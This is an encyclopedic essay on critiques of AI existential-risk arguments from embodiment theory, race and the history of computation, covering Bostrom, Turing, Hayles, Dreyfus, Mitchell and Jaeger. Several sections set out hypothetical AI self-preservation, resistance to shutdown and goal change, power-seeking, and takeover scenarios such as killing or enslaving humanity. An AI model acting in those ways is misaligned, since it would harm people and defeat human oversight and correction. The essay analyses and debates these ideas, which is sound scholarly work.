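# Critiques of AI existential-risk discourse from embodiment, race and the body

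## The argument that AI could end humanity, and three ways to criticise it

Existential-risk discourse about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of arguments, warnings and policies about the possibility that advanced machines will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the arguments for this danger over more than two decades. A smaller group of scholars, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, replies that the fear reflects the outlook of particular people, above all white, Western, professional men who value mind over body. These critics draw on the philosophy of embodiment, theories of race and the history of the idea that thinking is a kind of computation.

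### The risk argument in five steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its central term, "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would affect each person). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. Car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity could recover from it. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also counts permanent enslavement as terminal, so a risk can be existential even if humanity would survive it. Writers on AI usually put humans in the place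 of "intelligent life", so that an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

The same paper ranked possible causes of sudden extinction, roughly by probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humans might unknowingly be living in. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In Bostrom's example, someone asks such a system to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

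Most of the later argument is already present in that story. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Capability premise: machines could come to exceed humans at most tasks that confer power.
2. Goal premise: high capability does not guarantee goals compatible with human survival.
3. Power-seeking premise: gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with most goals.
4. Means premise: such a system could gain enough control over the world to disempower or kill everyone.
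5. Priority claim: this risk deserves attention and money ahead of many present harms.

The capability premise is about performance. It does not require a machine to be conscious, or to think in the way that people do.

The orthogonality thesis supports the goal premise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes it as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, so training a very good planner does not by itself produce one that cares about human welfare. The thesis alone shows only that a capable machine could have dangerous goals. To argue that the danger is likely, risk theorists add that it is hard to give a machine the goals its makers intend, and hard to be confident of success before releasing it. Tarsney, who defends part of the risk argument, regards the difficulty of that task as an open question.

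The power-seeking premise rests on the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In the stock example, a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Survival would help it with nearly any other task too, as would resources, information and protection against having its goals altered. Tarsney makes the idea precise by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. An intermediate goal is convergent if such an agent, acting rationally, would be more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that power meets this definition in a limited sense. The result predicts little in the many situations where nobody can tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power,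 which are the agents that worry risk theorists most.

The argument needs the means premise because a machine that seeks power is harmless if it cannot get it. Tarsney lists several ways a superhuman power-seeker could cause catastrophe. It might leave humans with no control simply by succeeding. It might use its power for a final goal that is ruinous for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people so that they could never interfere.

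The priority claim, unlike the others, concerns what people ought to do. In a 2013 article in *Global Policy*, Bostrom argued that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability). With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives. Counting future generations raises that figure by orders of magnitude.

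*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a different version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070: powerful AI agents will become feasible and affordable; people will have strong incentives to build them; safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans; this will grow until humanity is fully disempowered; and that will be an existential catastrophe. Unlike the five steps, Carlsmith's list includes a date and a claim about incentives, but it leaves out the question of priority.

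### Who holds the argument now

The question of whether AI could cause human extinction has moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported in September that leading figures in the field had backed a warning from inside Anthropic, one of the main AI companies. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Debate over such scenarios had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

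AI researchers' estimates of this risk vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey that asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

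*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 73% of American adults were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A fear this common is no longer confined to one social group, but that does not refute the critics, whose claims are mostly about the people who framed the argument and the assumptions they built into it.

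### The critics' vocabulary

Critics often discuss computationalism, the view that thinking is computation and can therefore run on any suitable machine, and the opposing embodiment thesis, the view that intelligence depends on having a body. Defenders of the embodiment thesis disagree about how strong this dependence is.

Racialisation is the process of assigning people or things to races and ranking them accordingly. In this literature, whiteness means a social position that is treated as the human default, rather than a skin colour. A writer of any skin colour who pictures someone educated, Western and well-off when writing about "humanity" is, on this account, writing from within whiteness. The theorist Sylvia Wynter calls this imagined person Man.

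The last term, the imaginary, comes from science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. An imaginary is a shared picture of the future, carried by stories and institutions, that guides what people fear, fund and regulate. Sheila Jasanoff's standard definition, from 2015, describes sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the idea). Jasanoff adds that these visions draw on shared ideas of a social order that science and technology could bring about and that would in turn support science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim applied the concept to nations when they introduced it in 2009. The 2015 version also covers companies, social movements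 and professional societies, so it can apply to a community of AI researchers and their funders.

Imaginaries can include feared futures, such as extinction, as well as desirable ones, and the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society gives *Frankenstein* as the most famous feared case. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the same programme, describes how imagined futures help to justify new investment and make policy legitimate. People can share, fund and legislate around an accurate picture of the future as well as a mistaken one, so an imaginary is not necessarily false. Few of the articles that Hendriks and colleagues reviewed, all published by the end of 2021, deal with race, so scholars who write about the racial content of AI imaginaries can draw on little of the general literature.

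### A premise, a reason for belief, a priority

A critic can attack a premise of the risk argument, the reasons people have for believing the argument, or the priorities and institutions that rest on it. Much confusion comes from assuming that a successful criticism of one also defeats the others.

Thorstad attacks a premise of the risk argument by pointing out that power can be useful to a machine without the machine pursuing it at any cost. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad finds that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this claim. This leaves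 a gap in the argument, but Thorstad does not present it as proof that AI is safe. Some of Thorstad's evidence is also weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, but a chatbot's refusal in conversation is little evidence of how a far more capable agent would act.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, criticises the reasons people believe the argument. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the idea has spread because effective altruism, a well-resourced movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good, gave it money and access to power, not because experts broadly agree that it is the most urgent problem. If O'Sullivan is right, the argument's popularity is poor evidence for it. The survey of researchers does not settle whether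 experts agree on the problem's urgency, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% without thinking it the most urgent problem.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) attacks priorities and institutions. It compares three texts: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. The paper concludes that each camp narrows the range of policies that governments consider, and that advocates of the extinction argument push for centralised control. One text per camp is a small base for claims about whole movements. But the complaint is clear, and it would still hold if the extinction risk were real, as would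 the familiar charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

A criticism that succeeds against one of these targets does not easily count against another. An insurance company has a financial motive to warn its customers about floods, but nobody can work out from that motive how high the river will rise. Similarly, O'Sullivan could be right about every grant and appointment, and the four premises could still be true. And if Thorstad has found a fatal gap in the power-seeking premise, the people who overlooked it may still have been careful and disinterested.

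Even a successful attack on one premise may not refute the priority claim. Carlsmith makes each of his six claims conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of his conclusion is the product of the six probabilities. If each claim has an 80% chance, the conclusion has a probability of about 26%. If a critic lowers one of them to 20%, that falls to about 7%, which is still ample cause for alarm for anyone who reasons as Bostrom does about expected value. To refute the priority claim, a critic would have to lower the probability much further, reject expected-value reasoning, or show that the money does nothing to reduce the risk.

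Someone can also accept all four premises but only part of the priority claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that lowering the danger of AI-caused extinction should be "a global priority", along with work on threats like pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit anyone to the view that extinction should come before discrimination or unsafe work.

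The targets are sometimes connected. Most people cannot check the premises and rely on specialists, so they have good reason to ask why the specialists believe what they do. Philosophers call the strongest form of this challenge a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has nothing to do with whether it is true.

### Discourse and systems

The critics come from literary and film studies, Black studies and postcolonial theory, science and technology studies, the history of computing, and philosophy. Most risk theorists write about AI systems, while most of these critics write about discourse: who tells the story of the dangerous machine, which older stories it resembles, who funds it and who is missing from it. Tarsney's paper, for example, consists largely of decision trees and utility functions, and the mathematics does not depend on the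 race or class of the person who wrote it. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask who wins and who loses in each text's vision of the future. Because such papers address different questions, they often don't contradict each other, and both can be correct.

The main exception is philosophers of embodiment, who make claims about what a machine without a living body could ever do. If the stronger claims are true, they undermine the capability premise, regardless of who believes it.

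## How thinking came to be described as computation that any machine could run

The capability premise depends on the assumption that something other than a living brain could do a brain's work. Many critics trace this assumption to René Descartes, who treated the mind as the real person and the body as an attachment. Mahendran (2011), in *Race and Computation*, describes the digital computer as a more radical version of Descartes's division between mind and body, and argues that race and computation both originate in that division. But the people who developed the idea of thinking as computation disagreed with Descartes, and with one another, more than this history suggests.

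### Reason as calculation

Descartes argued in the *Meditations* (1641) that he could doubt whether he had a body but not whether he was thinking. He concluded that he was essentially a thinking substance, with no size or shape, while bodies took up space and worked like clocks. But in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he had already given two reasons why no machine could pass for a person for long. It could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, and it would need a separate mechanism for each thing it did, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in any situation.

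Thomas Hobbes, a materialist who wrote a set of objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, described reasoning as "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz later tried to turn this idea into a method. He planned to give every simple concept a symbol and to write rules for combining the symbols, which he called a "calculus of reasoning", so that philosophers who disagreed could calculate who was right. In one of his schemes the symbols were numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", a rational animal, is 6, and "all humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2.

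Leibniz also designed a machine that could multiply, but he did not believe that a machine could have a mind. He wrote in 1714 that if someone enlarged a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walked around inside, they would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception.

### Clerks, neurons and messages

In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know if a mechanical method could decide whether any given statement in formal logic is provable. To define "mechanical method" precisely, he worked out what a human computer does. The person looks at a few symbols, keeps track of how far the work has got, writes or erases something and moves on. Turing's imaginary machine does the same on a paper tape divided into squares. It follows a finite table of rules that gives, for each combination of the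 machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

Turing proved that no such machine could decide every case. The same paper described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine once someone writes that machine's table on its tape. This answered one of Descartes's two reasons, because one mechanism could now do the work of many by following different instructions.

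In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts applied logic to the brain by treating a neuron as a switch that fires if enough of its inputs fire together. A switch with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs do, which is the logical operation "and". A threshold of one gives "or", and an input that blocks firing gives "not". Those three operations are enough to build any formula of elementary logic, so a network of such switches can compute any such formula. The model left out the chemistry and fine timing of real neurons.

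Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, supplied a measure of information in 1948. It depends only on how probable each possible message is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin gives one bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits on average, because the result is easier to predict. These figures don't depend on what heads or tails stands for. Shannon wrote that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem. But his theory does take the physical channel into account, since it calculates how much information a channel can carry from its bandwidth, signal power and noise.

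McCulloch, Pitts and Shannon took part in the Macy conferences, ten meetings held between 1946 and 1953. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), also took part, along with anthropologists and psychologists. The meetings gave these fields a common vocabulary for brains, machines and societies. The British physicist Donald MacKay argued there for a theory of information that included meaning, which he defined as the change a message makes in whoever receives it. Meaning in this sense is far harder to measure, and Shannon's definition prevailed.

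### A test by typewriter, and a theory of mind

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing liked the game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin or penalizing it for losing a beauty contest.

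Critics often quote that passage, but Turing said more about bodies. He thought it might be best to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, though he cited Helen Keller as evidence that eyes were not essential. He also allowed that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream could matter, because it might rule out the friendliness that arises "between white man and white man, or between black man and black man". He separated physical from intellectual capacities in deciding what to test, but he did not argue that bodies make no difference to minds.

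In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed the comparison between minds and machines into a theory of mind. He objected to the view that pain is a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus, whose brain is very different, can presumably be in pain too. He proposed defining pain by its role, as a state that is caused by injury and causes distress and efforts to escape. On this view, anything in a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever it is made of. The theory is called functionalism, and Putnam later abandoned it.

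In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that a "physical symbol system", meaning a physical machine that builds and transforms structures of symbols, has everything that general intelligent action requires. Their first evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the mid-1950s that proved 38 theorems from a standard work of logic. Before it ran on a computer, Simon gave cards to his family and some students and had each of them act out one part of the program.

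### Hayles on how information "lost its body"

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar with an advanced degree in chemistry, gives the best-known critical account of this history in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). The first of the book's three stories is "how information lost its body". In her account, Turing's game brought about an "erasure of embodiment" at the start of the computer age by making intelligence a matter of manipulating symbols instead of living and acting in the world. Shannon and Wiener then defined information as distinct from whatever carries it. Hayles writes that it was "a small step" from there to imagining information as a bodiless fluid that flows between media without loss.

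In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time and writes a program to simulate each layer. The patient presses a button to compare the simulation with the original tissue. If they feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Hayles sees this "Moravec test" as the logical successor to Turing's test, because it was meant to extend the claim that machines can think to the claim that they can become human beings.

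Hayles also asks why Turing began his game with a man and a woman. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges thought gender was a red herring, because a man who successfully imitates a woman's answers proves nothing. Hayles replies that Turing presented the two versions of the game as parallel. In both, the typed words suggest a body that may not match the one in the next room. Words gave Turing himself little protection when a court ordered hormone treatment after his conviction for homosexuality.

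Hayles is right about what the game leaves out but overstates what Turing concluded from it. According to Hayles, Turing argued that a failure to tell machine from human "proves" that machines can think. Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted only that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Moravec's patient still has a body after the operation, because the surgeon connects the simulation to a new robotic one, so Moravec treats only the original body as disposable.

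Hayles mainly objects to treating the body as disposable. She argues that thought depends "for its specificities on the embodied form enacting it". On this view a machine might think, but it would think differently, and Hayles expressly denies that embodiment separates humans who can think from machines that cannot. Her later book *Unthought* (2017) goes further and counts some technical systems as cognitive, though not conscious, because they interpret information in a context. In more recent writing on language models, she credits them with a kind of cognition but argues that their lack of bodily experience weakens the link between their words and the world. Her work therefore offers little support for rejecting the capability premise.

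### From the intelligence explosion to Bostrom

In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes the lecture in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how this might happen. He wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, which could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

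Later writers repeat the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the extinction argument, opens a paper on the intelligence explosion with the same passage.

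Good's argument depends on Turing's distinction between intellectual and physical capacities. It treats machine design as intellectual work and leaves out building the factory and waiting for experiments to finish. But Good wrote in the same paper that both memory and meaning would need physical embodiment in such a machine.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, uses the term "substrate independence" for the view that mental states can arise in many physical media, so that a silicon computer with the right computational structure could be conscious. His argument that we may be living in a simulation depends on this assumption, because it works only if simulated people have experiences. A weaker version of the assumption is enough for the argument, namely that a program would be conscious if it copied a human brain's computations in fine detail, for instance synapse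 by synapse. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that substrate independence is true, and reject the views of philosophers such as John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The argument for AI risk requires less than either paper assumes, because its capability premise is only about performance. If Searle is right that no program could feel or understand anything, the simulation argument fails, but the capability premise can still be true.

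Computationalism enters the risk argument through estimates of how powerful the hardware must be. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplies about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and gets roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec starts from the retina, whose work engineers could already reproduce, and scales up to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but both assume that what a brain contributes to intelligence can be counted in operations.

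### One program, two machines

The charge that computationalism does away with the body runs together two claims: that a program can run on many physical media, and that it needs none. A very small program is enough to separate them. This one multiplies 6 by 4 using only addition and subtraction:

1. Set the total to 0 and the counter to 4.
2. Add 6 to the total and take 1 from the counter.
3. If the counter is above 0, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

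Turing compared the electronic computer he used at Manchester with Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. Both machines could in principle run the same computation, so Turing concluded that electricity has no theoretical importance for computing.

| | Analytical Engine | Manchester computer |
|---|---|---|
| Total and counter at each stage | 0, 4; 6, 3; 12, 2; 18, 1; 24, 0 | 0, 4; 6, 3; 12, 2; 18, 1; 24, 0 |
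| What stores the numbers | Wheels and cards | Electronic tubes and magnetic tracks |
| Speed | About 100 times slower | About 100 times faster |
| Source of power | Steam | Electricity |
| People needed | Mechanics, and someone to punch the cards | Engineers, and someone to type in the program |

Substrate independence is a claim about the first row only. The program can run on wheels or on tubes, but it needs a working machine. If the steam fails after the second addition, the wheels stop at 12 and nobody gets an answer. Erasing information also releases heat, at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature, as Rolf Landauer argued in 1961. The program's inputs also have to come from outside it. If 6 is the number of eggs in a box and 4 the number of boxes on a shelf, a person or a camera has to count them.

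The machine a program runs on also affects what the program is good for. A program that steers a car is useless on a machine 100 times too slow. Turing set such differences aside when he called digital computers equivalent "considerations of speed apart", which is reasonable in mathematics.

Some critics blur the two claims. Mahendran writes that the digital computer "decouples the bodily from existence" and likens computation to an "angelic ascent" from the body. That describes a hope some people have for computers, but all actual computers are physical. Hayles is more careful. She calls it a further step to go from Shannon's definition of information to the idea that information is a bodiless fluid, but she gives little reason to think that Shannon took that step.

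Some enthusiasts for mind transfer also give too little weight to the physical medium. IEET's *Substrate Independence 101*, from a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, describes a common argument among philosophers and futurists that the software of the mind should be transferable because almost all software is written for general-purpose hardware. But software moves easily between computers because engineers standardised them, which nobody has done for brains. The article does warn that some kinds of transfer could break the continuity of experience as completely as brain death. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that gradual replacement or scanning of the brain would produce an enhanced "nonbiological system", which is a better term because such a system would still be physical.

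The risk theorist Bostrom keeps the claims apart in principle but sometimes neglects the physical requirements. The 2003 paper accepts physical limits on matter and energy, but it cites a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, "excluding cooling and power supply", that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that compares brains with computer hardware. The passage lists metabolism and cooling among the limits on brain size, but says of computers only that they can grow up to "very high physical limits". It does acknowledge that a program can be copied only as far as the available hardware allows. Bostrom's 1998 paper grants that a brain-like machine would need rich sensory input, but says that cameras, microphones and touch sensors easily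 provide it.

The critics have a good case that these passages neglect labour most, since they leave out the people who mine the metals, make the chips and keep the power on. This omission affects the means premise more than the capability premise, because people can interrupt a system that depends on chips, electricity and maintenance workers. Risk theorists can answer that a machine that needs electricity has a reason to secure its supply, which is the danger described in the power-seeking premise. Both points are sound, so this dependence gives people more protection the longer the machine needs them.

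### The reply that computationalism was an answer to Descartes

Defenders of computationalism can object that the critics have the history backwards. Descartes needed a second substance because he could not see how matter could reason. Computationalists answer that matter can reason if its parts are arranged so that their physical changes follow the rules of reasoning. Simon said in 1956 that the Logic Theorist had solved the mind-body problem by showing how a system made of matter could have the properties of mind. Turing wrote that he could not accept any part of the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul.

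Strictly speaking, functionalism does not rule out souls. Putnam pointed out that a body and a soul together could have the right organisation, just as a brain could. But nearly all computationalists have been materialists, and the accusation that they believe in a ghostly mind is false.

The critics can still defend a narrower claim, that people who disagree completely about what a mind is made of can agree about what to leave out of a description of it. Descartes left out the body because he thought the mind was another kind of thing, and Turing left it out of his game because he thought that made the game fairer. A materialist can object that both left out too much, and that intelligence depends on having a living body with needs and skills. Hubert Dreyfus pressed a version of that objection against Newell and Simon. It has to be settled by evidence about brains, bodies and machines, whatever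 computationalism owes to Descartes.

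## Whether intelligence needs a living body

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, spent four decades telling AI researchers that their programs lacked something every toddler has, which is a body to learn with. Later critics kept the complaint but changed its meaning, and the embodiment thesis now covers at least three claims:

- The learning thesis: a system needs a body to acquire intelligence.
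- The activity thesis: perceiving, moving and handling things are part of intelligence, not just a source of data for it.
- The life thesis: only living beings, which maintain themselves, have goals of their own.

Someone can accept one of these theses and reject the others. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in 1995 that left him able to move little more than one eyelid, and he dictated a book by blinking. His case is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence consists largely of bodily movement, but it is compatible with the learning thesis, because he had the use of his body for 43 years before the stroke.

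### Skill before rules

Dreyfus took his main idea from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) treats the body as a way of knowing the world, rather than an object that the mind steers. One of his examples is an organist who has to perform on an unfamiliar instrument with the stops in different places. An hour's practice is enough. Nobody could memorise the position of every key and stop in that time, so Merleau-Ponty concludes that the organist knows the instrument through hands and feet. Typists, similarly, can hit the right letters without being able to say where they are. (Merleau-Ponty writes as if this body could be anyone's, which the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon disputed from the experience of being seen as Black.)

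In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus used this account of skill against the symbol-processing programs of Newell and Simon. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled people usually respond to a situation directly, without consulting rules.
2. They can do this because their bodies, needs and past practice make the important things stand out.
3. A program without a body has to work out what is important from stated facts and rules.
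4. It then needs more rules to decide which of those rules apply, and more again to apply these, without end.
5. So a program without a body cannot acquire common sense.

Dreyfus argued that even knowing what a chair is involves knowing that knees bend, that backs get tired and that it is sometimes rude to sit down. If he was right, the capability premise fails for software without a body, because it would lack common sense and do badly at most tasks that confer power. The premise would still hold for a robot that learned through its own body.

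For a long time events favoured Dreyfus. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by asking specialists for their rules. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that these programs broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on knowledge they did not know they had.

The third step of the argument is less convincing now, because a neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its internal connections, without anyone having to state the rules. Dreyfus anticipated this problem and replied, in a 1992 edition of his book, that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their size, needs and desires. This weaker claim implies that a network without a body would learn something different from what a person learns, but leaves open how useful that might be.

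Experimental evidence also suggests that movement matters for learning. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day when they put them in pairs in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair could walk around, and a bar connected it to a basket that carried the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. The walking kittens learned to put out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid a steep drop. The carried kittens learned this only after they had spent a couple of days moving freely in the light.

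This is good evidence that seeing is not enough for learning to guide one's own movements, but much weaker evidence about learning to reason. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, may never crawl or walk, but they usually develop normal intelligence. Although they have working senses and people who talk to them, their development suggests that a child can learn to reason with much less bodily activity than the learning thesis implies.

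### Robots that did without a plan

At MIT in the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks came to think that AI should start with sensing and movement rather than with models and plans. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build an internal model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved, often very slowly. Brooks, whose slogan was that the world is its own best model, connected sensing directly to movement, in layers. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles. Another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Higher layers could override lower ones, which otherwise kept running. One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices without a stored map of the building.

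Animals took vastly longer to evolve good perception and movement than humans took to add language and logic. Brooks inferred from this that perception and movement are the harder part and that reasoning depends on them. He also took his robots as evidence that simple circuits interacting with their surroundings can produce competent behaviour without a central reasoner. He concluded that intelligence lies largely in this interaction, and that a program that only manipulates symbols leaves most of it out.

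Moravec, the roboticist who imagined the brain-scanning surgeon, started from the same evolutionary premise but reached nearly the opposite view of the body's importance. He agreed that reasoning was, in words that Mitchell quotes, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He also made the observation known as Moravec's paradox, that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. He took this as a sign of how much computing power perception would need, not as a reason why machines could never perceive.

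*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, turned the activity thesis into a general theory of cognition called enactivism. They argue that what an organism can perceive depends on its senses and on what it can do, and that it does not build an inner picture of a world that is already there. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and humans have three, so the number of colours in a meadow depends on which animal is looking. The book uses Held and Hein's experiment with kittens to illustrate that perceiving is something an animal does.

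The activity thesis would weaken the risk argument's capability premise only if software without a body performed worse at the tasks the premise concerns, such as programming, persuasion and finance. Defenders of the thesis can't show this by defining intelligence to include handling objects. Under that definition, software without hands is less intelligent than a plumber, but it might still outperform every human at those tasks.

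### Mitchell on the brain and the paperclip machine

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The last is that "intelligence is all in the brain". She criticizes the view that the mind is an information processor and the body merely delivers input and carries out commands. She says that estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, including one by Carlsmith, reflect this view and assume that no body is needed.

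Her evidence comes from several fields. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control thinking are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement. Linguists and psychologists argue that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones, as when they say that prices rise or that two friends are close. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, makes the point more mildly. It grants that the brain alone is responsible for intelligence, but adds that the brain is hard to understand without considering its body and surroundings. This is sensible advice for neuroscientists, and it is consistent with the whole risk argument.

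Mitchell goes further and uses embodiment against the goal premise. She argues that human intelligence closely integrates emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. Psychology and neuroscience do not support the idea that "pure rationality" could exist apart from these. Bostrom's example of a paperclip machine that is brilliant at engineering and pursues one absurd goal therefore rests on a mistaken intuition. So does an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a machine that has to restore carbon dioxide levels decides to remove the human population.

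This is one of the few embodiment arguments aimed at the goal premise, but it is weaker than it looks because all the evidence is about humans. Evolution produced human reasoning and feeling together, but that does not show that engineers must do the same. Mitchell concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. Common sense is also knowledge of what people want, and one can know this without wanting it too. A confidence trickster, for example, understands what would upset the victim. Russell's machine could know that people would object to its plan, and risk theorists would say that this knowledge makes it more dangerous, because it would expect resistance.

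### Goals of one's own

The life thesis comes from another part of Varela's work. In the early 1970s, he and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana proposed that living things differ from everything else because they produce themselves, a property they called autopoiesis. A cell makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes it. Later enactivists, including Thompson, connected this idea to value. In their account, sugar has value only because organisms such as bacteria need it. A bacterium can die, so things can go well or badly for it, and it swims towards sugar for its own sake.

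The systems biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger has made the fullest case that this rules out artificial agents. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues in these steps:

1. A true agent sets and pursues its own goals.
2. Organisms do this because they have to keep producing themselves to stay alive, and staying alive is the goal from which the others grow.
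3. An algorithm does not produce itself. People supply its instructions, data, objective and hardware, and anyone can store, delete and reload it without making any difference to how it runs.
4. So an algorithm has no goals of its own and is not an agent.
5. General intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals.
6. So no algorithm of the present kind can have general intelligence.

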